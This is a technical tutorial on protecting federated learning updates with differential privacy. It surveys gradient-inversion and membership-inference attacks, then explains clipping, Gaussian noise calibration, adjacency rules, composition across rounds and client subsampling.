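# Clipping and Gaussian Noise for Differentially Private Federated Model Updates

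## What can a federated update reveal, and what does differential privacy promise?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners, called clients, which may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes. The server never receives the raw data, but an attacker can sometimes infer it from the changes. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much anyone can learn this way. Federated learning usually achieves it by shrinking any client's change that exceeds a maximum length (clipping), then adding random noise from a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution.

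The standard training procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters, θ. Each selected client uses its own data to compute a gradient, which is the list of slopes of the model's error (the loss) with respect to each parameter. It takes a small step against the gradient and repeats, often for several passes over the data. Then it uploads its model update, Δ, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to θ. In the original pseudocode the clients upload whole models instead, but the result is the same because they all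 start from the same θ.

McMahan and colleagues argued that this design helps privacy because an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it still allows an update to reveal everything in the raw data. The second depends on the model, and their footnote gives a counterexample. If the model has one set of parameters per word, the gradient is zero for the parameters of any word the user never typed, so the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed.

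### How an update gives data away

A slightly richer model can leak the input itself. Take one linear layer with a bias, where output i is aᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for an input x. By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss L for a single example are

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂aᵢ) x  and  ∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂aᵢ.

The weight gradient is the input x multiplied by the slope ∂L/∂aᵢ, and the bias gradient is that slope, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If x = (3, 1) and the slope is 0.2, the client's weight gradient is (0.6, 0.2) and its bias gradient is 0.2, and the division gives (3, 1). A client that takes one gradient step uploads these gradients times the learning rate, which cancels in the division.

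With more than one example, the trick recovers only a blend of the inputs. If a second input (1, 5) with slope 0.6 is added, the averaged gradients become (0.6, 1.6) and 0.4. Their ratio is (1.5, 4), a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. Much of the attack literature is about undoing this mixing.

In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) undo it with a malicious server that sends the client specially crafted parameters. Their attack uses a layer with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs, so each neuron responds only to records on one side of a boundary. The server makes these boundaries parallel and subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons, which isolates the records in the slice between their boundaries. An algebraic test then certifies whether a slice holds a single record. Against a client with 2,048 census income records,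 the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, with no false reconstructions. The client trained a small fully connected network and used all its data in a single gradient step per round. These conditions made the attack easier, but networks of that type are common for tabular data.

Most networks don't allow such a clean division. The general method, gradient inversion, goes back to work by Zhu and colleagues in 2019. The attacker guesses the data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the observed one. Early demonstrations on images looked alarming, but more recent tests are less so. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern image classifiers at full resolution, with a single image per update and the label already known. The attack recovered recognisable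 structure from only one of the five architectures, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise.

That finding is limited because it assumes a server that follows the protocol and has no learned prior about what the images look like, and it rests on one target image per setting. Valadi and colleagues also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they did manage to invert. They describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might expose patients through gradient inversion, and the project did not continue.

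Text appears more vulnerable than images. *MineGrad* (2026) reports near-perfect recovery of text from the gradients of LoRA fine-tuning, a method that trains only small added matrices instead of the whole model, on four language models of the BERT family. In that attack, the server sees each client's gradient separately. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, show that another client can also recover text, using only the average gradient. The attacking client works out this average by comparing the shared model before and after a round, then subtracts its own contribution. The word-fragment parameters with non-zero gradients reveal which fragments the other clients used, the same leak described in the 2016 footnote. The attacker assembles candidate sentences, checks whether each one's gradient could be part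 of the average, subtracts the gradients of confirmed sentences and searches the remainder.

This attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, in a range where earlier attacks recovered none. The full attack needs a language model with "parallel-residual" layers, such as Pythia or GPT-J, and the share it recovers falls towards zero as more text is averaged. In one series of tests, it recovered about 43% at 512 sentences. It would probably fail against a phone deployment that averages thousands of users per round, but it may work against four hospitals with a few dozen notes each. Averaging therefore makes recovery harder but does not guarantee privacy. The same caution applies to secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

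An attacker may also want to learn only whether a given record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. Membership is already sensitive if the training set is, say, the patients of one clinic. The attack works because models usually fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests membership. de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, ran such attacks on models from a red-teaming event held by NIST, the US standards institute. Against one client's unprotected model, a loss-based attack identified 92% of the members while wrongly flagging at most 1% of non-members. However, the test covered only 13 members and 103 non-members, and the model had trained for 100 passes on a few dozen records with 125,767 features each, conditions that strongly favour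 memorisation.

Under milder conditions, updates reveal less, at least to a passive attacker. On Texas100, a hospital dataset, *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports a membership inference accuracy of about 0.64 for an attacker who only watches federated averaging, and about 0.90 for one who also sends poisoned updates crafted to make members stand out.

### A limit that covers every attack

The evidence so far depends on the architecture, the batch size, the type of data and how clever the attacker is. A defence tuned to the known attacks would need retuning after each new paper. Differential privacy gets around this by constraining the training procedure itself. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and outputs a model, and call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if they differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible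 outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The presence of one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output would have the same distribution with or without anyone's data, so it would be perfectly private but useless. δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of clients, because a procedure that publishes the complete data of one randomly chosen client satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) used δ = 10⁻⁹ with 763,430 users.

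If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, any function of its output that doesn't use the raw data again is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. Das and Mishra (2024) call this post-processing invariance in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*. It lets the server average, round, compress or publish a protected result without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee also holds against gradient inversion and any future attack that uses only the protected output, because these attacks are functions of that output too. The protection applies only after noise is added. If the server receives raw updates and adds noise to their average, the guarantee limits what others can learn from the noised model, but the server still sees the raw updates.

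### Which data counts as one unit

The definition is silent on what "differ in one unit" means, and two guarantees with the same ε can differ enormously on this point.

Papers differ in their choice of adjacency rule. Under the add-or-remove rule, two datasets are adjacent when one has an extra unit; under the replacement rule, they are adjacent when one unit has different contents. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that protection under the first rule implies protection under the second, because a replacement is one removal followed by one addition. ε can double across those two steps, so comparing ε values between papers requires checking which rule each paper uses.

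The bigger choice is the size of the unit being protected. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses a dataset of taxi trips as an example. A guarantee for single trips hides whether any one trip took place but may reveal roughly how often a person travels, while a guarantee for each person hides whether that person took a taxi at all. Similarly, in federated learning, record-level privacy protects one example in a client's data, while client-level privacy protects everything the client holds.

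If someone has typed the same password into a phone keyboard ten times, record-level privacy compares training on all ten copies with training on nine. A model that memorised the password from ten copies could probably have done so from nine. Comparing ten copies with none takes ten such steps, and the guarantee weakens with each one. According to Das and Mishra, for a group of k records, ε grows to kε and δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A record-level guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ thus becomes ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.013 for the password. These are upper limits, so the real leak may be smaller, but the record-level guarantee doesn't ensure that it is. McMahan and colleagues point out that one user can contribute many thousands of examples to a language model, which makes the converted guarantee too weak to be useful. They therefore define adjacency by adding or removing all of one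 user's examples at once, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how many times the user typed the password.

A client does not always correspond to one person. Someone with two phones counts as two clients. If the client is a hospital, client-level privacy hides the whole hospital's contribution, which is difficult when only a few hospitals take part, so protecting each patient may be more sensible.

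A client-level guarantee also protects single records from someone who sees only the noised result, because changing one record is one way of changing a client's data. Here too, ε can double under the add-or-remove rule. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* that client-level noise gives no guarantee for single records. This is true for an intruder on the device who reads gradients during local training, before any noise is added, but not for someone who sees only the noised result.

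### What a value of ε allows an attacker to do

On its own, "ε = 4.6" tells most people nothing. It becomes concrete once the attacker has a yes-or-no task: look at the output and decide whether a certain client took part. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers yes. The true-positive rate is then the probability of landing in S when the client did take part, and the false-positive rate is the probability of landing there when it did not. Put these into the definition and it reads

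true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that this kind of limit on error rates, applied in both directions, is equivalent to differential privacy. The second direction gives another ceiling, 1 − (1 − δ − false-positive rate)/e^ε, which is the lower of the two when ε is large. Leaving out δ, the ceilings are:

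| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 4.6 | 99.5 | about 10% | 99% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 100% | 100% |

Blind guessing has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so at ε = 1 even the best attacker's true-positive rate is less than three times a guesser's at the same false-positive rate. De Carvalho Bertoli measured a true-positive rate of 92% at 1% false positives. That would be impossible under a record-level ε of 1, where the ceiling is 2.7%, but possible under an ε of 4.6.

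McMahan and colleagues reached that last value, ε = 4.6, for their language model. They say that someone who inspects the finished model cannot tell whether a particular person's data helped train it, but the definition guarantees less than that at ε = 4.6. An attacker who wrongly flags one in a thousand non-participants might still identify a tenth of the participants. At ε = 50, the formula places no practical limit on what an attacker could learn.

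This ceiling holds for the worst case, including an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and real attackers usually know far less. Reconstructing data is also harder than inferring membership. Someone who has never seen a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. At ε = 10, the chance of recovering it from the model is therefore at most about 2%, plus δ, even though the same ε offers almost no protection against membership inference.

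### Notation

Notation varies between papers, and σ is the most confusing case. McMahan and colleagues use it for the standard deviation of the noise, while Wei and colleagues use it for the ratio of that standard deviation to the sensitivity, so "σ = 1" can describe very different amounts of noise. The table gives each symbol a single meaning. Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

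| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Clipping threshold: the greatest length an update may keep. McMahan and colleagues write S. |
| Sensitivity | The most that a computed quantity, such as the sum of the updates, can change in length when one protected unit's data changes |
| σ | Standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, of one update, of the sum or of the average as stated |
| z | Noise multiplier: σ divided by the sensitivity. For a sum of updates with sensitivity C, σ = zC. |
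| (ε, δ) | Privacy budget, for a single round or a whole training run as stated |
| ρ | Privacy loss under zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related measure that adds up across rounds and converts to (ε, δ) |

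## How do clipping and Gaussian noise make one round private?

Clipping limits how much any one client can change the sum of a round's updates. The server can use that limit to calculate how much Gaussian noise must be added to the sum to hide any one client's effect.

### The clipping rule

Let u be a client's update and ‖u‖ its Euclidean length. Clipping at a threshold C replaces u with

clip(u) = u × min(1, C/‖u‖).

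Clipping shrinks an update longer than C to length C and leaves a shorter one unchanged. For example, the update u = (6, −2, 3) has length √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. If C = 3.5, clipping multiplies u by 3.5/7 = 0.5 to give (3, −1, 1.5), which has length 3.5. The update (1, 2, 2) has length 3, so it stays the same.

Clipping scales every coordinate by the same factor, so the update keeps its original direction. The clipped update has length at most C, regardless of the client's data, learning rate, or number of gradient steps.

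McMahan and colleagues also tried clipping each layer of the network separately, because the updates to different layers can differ greatly in length. If each of the m layers has a threshold of C/√m, the whole update still has length at most C, which is the only bound the privacy analysis requires. For example, with four layers and a threshold of 0.5 for each, the whole update has length at most √(4 × 0.5²) = 1.

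The threshold C must not depend on the unprotected updates of the same round. If the server set C to their median length, one client could shift the median, which would change everyone else's clipped update as well as its own.

### How far one client can move the sum

Suppose a client joins the round. The other clients' updates don't change, because those clients started from the same shared model and trained on their own data. The sum therefore changes by exactly the new client's clipped update, which has length at most C. Removing a client also changes the sum by at most C, so the sum has sensitivity C under the add-or-remove rule.

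Replacing a client's clipped update can change the sum more than adding or removing one. If the update changes from a to b, the sum changes by b − a, whose length can reach 2C when a and b point in opposite directions. With C = 1, a switch from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, −0.8) changes the sum by (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) therefore uses a sensitivity of 2C for one clipped round.

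A third rule suits systems that select a fixed number of participants, because it keeps that number unchanged. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) analyses private training under this rule, called "zero-out" adjacency, which replaces a record with a "ghost" that always contributes zero. Applied to clients, the rule again gives a sensitivity of C, because the sum loses only one clipped update.

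The factor of 2 also appears when a client adds noise to its own upload before sending it. The server knows that the client took part, so the noise only has to hide what the upload contains. Two possible uploads from the same client can be as much as 2C apart, so the noise has to be scaled to that distance.

The same reasoning works for single records if the client clips each record's gradient. In *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026) have each client clip the gradients of its n records to a bound B and then average them. Replacing one record changes the average by at most 2B/n, and they scale the noise to that amount. With B = 1 and 1,000 records, the sensitivity is 0.002. Clipping only the finished update does not guarantee a sensitivity this small, because one record can influence every later step of local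 training. Some analyses assume that it does, but this assumption is disputed.

Federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so even after clipping, a client with a hundred times another's weight could move the sum a hundred times as far. McMahan and colleagues therefore cap each client's weight at 1. The weight grows with the number of examples up to a chosen limit and stays at 1 beyond it, so the weighted update still has length at most C.

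Averaging the sum raises another problem, because the number of participants can also change. Suppose 99 clients of equal weight upload the same vector of length C, and a hundredth joins with its exact opposite. The true average falls in length from C to 0.98C, a change of 2C/100. If the server divides by 100 in both cases, the result falls from 0.99C to 0.98C, a change of only C/100. McMahan and colleagues prove general bounds for both methods. The sensitivity is at most C divided by the expected total weight if the server divides by that weight. If it divides by the actual weight, with a minimum to prevent division by a very small number, the sensitivity is at most 2C divided by that minimum.

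### Why noise needs clipping

Without clipping, no finite amount of noise is enough to make the round differentially private. Consider a linear model that predicts the length of a hospital stay and trains on squared error, so its gradient is proportional to the prediction error. If the model predicts 8 days and the recorded stay is 10, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is −4. If a typing error turns 10 into 10,000, the slope becomes −19,984, and its magnitude has no upper limit as the error grows. For any finite σ the server chooses, some possible record would move the sum by a million times σ, and an attacker would immediately detect its presence. Differential privacy must hold for every adjacent pair of datasets, including pairs that differ by such a record.

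In logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, a single example's gradient never exceeds length 1. McMahan and colleagues note that neural network updates generally have no bound that can be known in advance, so clipping has to impose one.

Scaling the noise to the longest update in the round would reveal an outlier through the noise level. If 999 updates have length at most 1 and one has length 1,000, the server would add about a thousand times more noise when that client takes part than when it doesn't. Anyone who saw the result could tell the two cases apart from its size alone.

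### The privacy loss of Gaussian noise

After clipping, the server adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the sum. Suppose two adjacent datasets have exact sums f and f′. The difference between the sums, v = f′ − f, has length at most the sensitivity, which most papers write as Δ.

Given an output y, the attacker can ask how much likelier it is under the first dataset than under the second. The logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss, L. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm leaves only the squared distances from y to the two centres:

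L = (‖y − f′‖² − ‖y − f‖²) / (2σ²).

If the first dataset is the true one, then y = f + n, where n is the noise. Substituting this gives

L = (‖v‖² − 2 n·v) / (2σ²).

The only random part is n·v, which is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²‖v‖² because it is a weighted sum of independent normal draws. So L is normal, with mean ‖v‖²/(2σ²) and variance ‖v‖²/σ². In the worst case, ‖v‖ equals Δ, and L has mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². In terms of the noise multiplier z = σ/Δ, the mean is 1/(2z²) and the standard deviation is 1/z.

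The individual entries of v and the number of parameters no longer appear. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so only the noisy output's component along the line between f and f′ helps the attacker. This is why clipping bounds the Euclidean length of an update.

Laplace noise, another standard choice, can achieve δ = 0, but it scales with the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. For a vector of length C with d entries, that sum can reach C√d, which is a thousand times C for a model with a million parameters. In an experiment in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018), the sensitivity of the mean of n vectors was √d/n for Gaussian noise and d/n for Laplace noise.

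Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0 when Δ is above zero. The privacy loss is normally distributed, so it exceeds any fixed ε with some positive probability, which δ must account for.

### The classical rule

The usual proof bounds the probability that the privacy loss L exceeds ε. Any set S of outputs can be split into those with L ≤ ε and those with L > ε. Each output in the first part is at most e^ε times as likely under the first dataset as under the second, so this part satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The second part adds at most the probability that L exceeds ε. If that probability is at most δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

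Because L is normal, this probability equals the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

t = εz − 1/(2z).

A standard bound puts that chance at no more than ½e^(−t²/2), which is at most δ once t reaches √(2 ln(0.5/δ)). If the term 1/(2z) were absent, z could be √(2 ln(0.5/δ))/ε. The classical rule raises 0.5 to 1.25 to make up for that term:

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the rule gives z ≈ 4.84, so the privacy loss has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.21. A typical output, with a loss within one standard deviation of the mean, multiplies the attacker's odds by between 0.83 and 1.26. A loss above 1 is more than 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in a million rounds.

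The proof covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang state the rule with that restriction, as does *Understanding Clipped FedAvg* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A larger ε allows a smaller z, which increases the neglected term 1/(2z). Eventually the change from 0.5 to 1.25 is too small to cover that term.

### The exact condition

The classical proof requires more noise than necessary for two reasons. It uses a loose tail bound, and it makes δ cover the whole probability that L > ε. Under the definition, δ has to cover only the amount by which that probability exceeds e^ε times the probability of the same outcomes under the second dataset.

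Balle and Wang remove both kinds of waste. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value of Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] over all sets S. The worst set contains exactly the outputs that are more than e^ε times likelier under D than under D′, in other words those with L > ε. Under D, the loss has mean +Δ²/(2σ²), as above. Under D′, the same quantity has mean −Δ²/(2σ²) and the same variance. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, the two probabilities combine to

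δ = Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ).

Balle and Wang also prove that the right-hand side grows with the distance between the two sums, so a σ that satisfies the condition at the full sensitivity Δ also satisfies it for every closer pair. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, so the smallest σ that satisfies it adds only as much noise as the privacy guarantee requires.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition gives z ≈ 3.73 instead of the classical 4.84, which cuts the noise variance by about 40%. At this noise level, the privacy loss exceeds 1 with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, sixteen times δ, but the guarantee still holds because the factor e^ε allows for most of that probability. At the classical z = 4.84, the true δ for ε = 1 is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, well below the nominal 10⁻⁵.

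The sign of the mean is easy to get wrong. *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026) gives the privacy loss a negative mean when it should be positive. As a result, its noise condition is εz + 1/(2z) ≥ √(2 ln(0.5/δ)), with a plus where the minus should be. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the mistake does no harm, because the condition still requires z of about 4.54. But at ε = 10, z = 0.30 satisfies the condition, while the true δ at that noise level is about 0.06 instead of 10⁻⁵.

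A computer can easily find the exact σ, although no formula gives it directly. The right-hand side falls as σ rises, so a program can start with one value that is too small and one that is too large, then repeatedly halve the interval between them until it is narrow enough. Balle and Wang use this method and rearrange the expression to avoid numerical errors.

For a calculation by hand, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, offer a slightly larger σ that is valid for every ε when δ is below 0.5:

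σ = Δ (c + √(c² + ε)) / (ε√2),  where c = √(ln(2/(√(16δ + 1) − 1))).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives z ≈ 4.61 for ε = 1 and z ≈ 0.54 for ε = 10, compared with exact values of 3.73 and 0.50.

### How much noise each budget needs

The table gives the z required at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a single release in which every client takes part. Selecting clients at random lowers the required z, and running more rounds raises it. The last column shows how often the best possible attacker detects a participating client while wrongly flagging 1% of non-participants, if the noise follows the exact condition.

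| ε | z, classical rule | z, exact condition | Best true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.45 | 30.75 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.69 | 7.03 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.42 (not proved) | 1.99 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.97 (not proved) | 0.89 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.48 (too little) | 0.50 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.10 (too little) | 0.15 | over 99.99% |

The last column comes from another description of the same noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) shows that detecting one client in a Gaussian-noised result is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ = Δ/σ = 1/z. In the worst case, the two problems are equally hard. The attacker's best strategy is to guess that the mean is μ whenever the draw exceeds a cut-off. With the cut-off set to give 1% false positives, this detects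 a share Φ(μ − 2.33) of the participants.

These rates are much lower than the ceilings that follow from the definition alone. At ε = 10, the rate is 37%, while the ceiling is over 99.99%. They differ because one (ε, δ) pair describes only part of what the noise does. At z = 3.73, the same release satisfies (1, 10⁻⁵) and also roughly (0.5, 0.004) and (1.5, 10⁻⁹). The last pair shows that the tail beyond ε = 1 is harmless here. With Gaussian noise, a loss that exceeds ε usually exceeds it by only a little, so papers that describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails wrongly suggest that everything leaks once in 100,000 rounds.

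As a rough guide, Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%. These labels are their judgement, not part of the theorem. By this scale, a single round is reasonably private at ε = 2 and between borderline and non-private at ε = 10, where μ = 2.

### What goes wrong at large ε

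The two columns of z cross between ε = 5 and ε = 10. Zhao and colleagues put the crossing at ε ≈ 8.43 for δ = 10⁻⁵ and at 7.47 for δ = 10⁻³. The classical rule adds too little noise above the crossing. For ε between 1 and the crossing, it adds enough, although its original proof doesn't cover that range.

The formulas diverge because the classical σ falls in proportion to 1/ε, while the σ actually required falls more slowly. Balle and Wang prove that, for any δ of practical interest, the required σ cannot fall below Δ/√(2ε) once ε is large. Multiplying ε by 100 divides the classical σ by 100 but divides this lower limit by only 10.

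At ε = 50 and δ = 0.01, the classical rule gives z ≈ 0.062. The two possible sums then lie 16 standard deviations apart, so the noise hides almost nothing. The exact condition gives a true δ of about 0.9999994 at this noise level, instead of the intended 0.01. Meeting the stated budget requires z ≈ 0.125, which is twice as much noise, but the two sums are still 8 standard deviations apart and the noise offers no useful protection.

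Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers published from 2014 to 2018 that applied the classical rule, or an older version of it, at values of ε where it fails. A typical case used ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, for which the rule gives z = 0.31 but the exact condition requires 0.35. This small shortfall raises the true δ to about 0.04, four times the stated value.

*Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) and *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025) still present the classical formula as sufficient without restricting ε. A reader who applies it at ε = 10 will add too little noise.

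### The budget sets z, and C sets the scale

The exact condition depends on σ and Δ only through their ratio, z = σ/Δ. A privacy budget therefore fixes z, and σ is z times the sensitivity Δ. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) explain that in the closely related case of clipped gradients, the clipping constant controls the sensitivity, while the noise multiplier mainly determines ε and δ.

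The value of σ alone therefore doesn't determine the privacy guarantee. Adding noise with σ = 0.01 to the sum gives z = 10 if C = 0.001, which is strong protection for one round, but z = 0.01 if C = 1, which is essentially none. Readers can't work out the guarantee from σ unless the paper also reports the clipping threshold and the adjacency rule.

Lowering the threshold C while keeping z fixed does not improve privacy. Suppose every update in a round is longer than C. Halving C halves both the clipped updates and the noise, so the sum has the same signal-to-noise ratio. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) therefore sets the threshold to 1 throughout its analysis and rescales afterwards. In practice, some updates are shorter than C, so the choice of C affects accuracy.

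The adjacency rule affects the privacy guarantee because it changes the sensitivity. Suppose a server adds noise with σ = 3.73C to the sum. Under the add-or-remove rule, the sensitivity is C, so z is 3.73 and the round satisfies ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Under the replacement rule, the sensitivity is 2C, so the same noise gives z ≈ 1.87 and ε rises to about 2.2. To keep ε = 1 under replacement, the server would have to double σ to 7.46C.

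These figures don't depend on the number of participants, because the same noise on the sum hides one client whether the sum covers ten clients or ten thousand. When the server divides the sum by the number of clients, it also divides the noise. At σ = 3.73C, the noise on each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.37C with 10 clients and 0.0037C with 1,000. Each client has the same protection in both rounds, but the smaller group gets a much noisier model update. A client that protects its own upload must add all the noise itself. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it needs noise with σ = 7.46C on every coordinate of an update whose total length is at most C.

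## How much noise does a budget require over many rounds?

A training run releases a noisy sum every round, so an attacker can combine several results that depend on the same client's data. Suppose the client's clipped update is the same in all T rounds. An attacker who knows the other clients' updates can subtract them from each sum and average the results. Averaging leaves the client's update unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the independent noise by a factor of √T. To protect the client as well as in a single round, the server has to add noise with √T times the standard deviation to each sum.

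### Adding up the rounds

We can make this exact using the privacy loss L. Suppose every client takes part in every round. In the worst case, the loss from one round is normal with mean 1/(2z²) and variance 1/z². The noise is independent between rounds, so the means and variances add, and the total loss after T rounds is normal with mean T/(2z²) and variance T/z². A single round at multiplier z/√T has the same mean and variance, so it leaks exactly as much as T rounds at multiplier z.

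In real training, each round starts from the model the previous round produced. The result still holds because the bound on one round's privacy loss applies whatever model the round starts from.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget of ε = 1 requires a noise multiplier of z = 3.73 for one round and z = 37.3 for 100 rounds. If the server kept z at 3.73 for all 100 rounds, ε would rise to about 14.4.

Basic composition, which adds the budgets of the rounds, requires far more noise. Under this rule, T rounds that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (Tε, Tδ). Each of the 100 rounds would then have to meet ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁷, which takes z ≈ 362. The rule assumes that every round reaches its worst case, which almost never happens. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives an example with Laplace noise in which the total privacy loss can reach Tε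 only if all T noise draws fall on the same side, which has probability 2⁻ᵀ.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) offers a simple way to keep the books. A procedure satisfies it with parameter ρ if, for every t ≥ 0,

E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ).

A Gaussian round meets this condition with ρ = 1/(2z²). The values of ρ add up across rounds, so T rounds cost

ρ = T/(2z²),  which converts to  ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

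For 100 rounds at z = 37.3, ρ is 0.036 and the conversion gives ε ≈ 1.32, although the true value is 1. The conversion overestimates ε because it uses a simple bound on the tail of the privacy loss. To certify ε = 1 this way, the server needs z = 49. Steinke also gives a tighter conversion that lowers this to about 40.

| Rounds | z, exact | z, zCDP with the simple conversion | z, adding ε and δ |
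|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 4.90 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 36 |
| 100 | 37.3 | 49.0 | 362 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 155 | 3,620 |

All values are for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with full participation. The exact column applies only to Gaussian noise. zCDP is useful when a system mixes different kinds of release, because any release that satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 adds at most ε²/2 to ρ. For example, a count published at ε = 0.1 adds 0.005.

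Auddy and colleagues scale the noise in their federated method with the square root of the number of iterations. For K iterations, a client with n records and gradient bound B adds noise with σ = 2B√K/(μn), where a smaller μ means stronger privacy. With B = 1, n = 1,000 and μ = 0.5, one iteration needs σ = 0.004 and 100 iterations need σ = 0.04. In their simulations, more iterations reduced the estimation error at first but then increased it, because the added noise outweighed the benefit of more training.

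Only the rounds in which a client takes part count towards its T. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training that goes through the data in a fixed order. E passes at noise multiplier z then leak as much as one release at z/√E, however many rounds each pass contains. If a run has 1,000 rounds but each client joins only 10 of them, ε = 1 requires z = 11.8 instead of 118.

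### Sampling clients at random

The server can lower z further if it chooses the participants at random and keeps the choice secret. The standard scheme is Poisson sampling, in which each client joins each round independently with probability q.

Let D contain a certain client and let D′ be the same population without it. With probability 1 − q the client sits out, and the output has the same distribution as under D′. With probability q it takes part, and the ordinary one-round guarantee applies. Together,

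Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (1 − q) Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + q (e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ).

Collecting terms shows that the sampled round satisfies

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))  and  δ′ = qδ.

Steinke also proves the other direction. At q = 0.01, sampling reduces a round's ε from 1 to ε′ = 0.017, which is close to qε, but it reduces an ε of 10 only to 5.4. When ε is large, sampling subtracts about ln(1/q) instead of multiplying by q, so it cannot make up for adding very little noise in a round.

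Over a whole run, ε grows roughly in proportion to q√(T ln(1/δ))/z, provided that q is small and z is not. Sampling clients thus changes the factor √T to q√T. With q = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, q√T = 1, so ε for the whole run is about the same as for one round in which every client participates.

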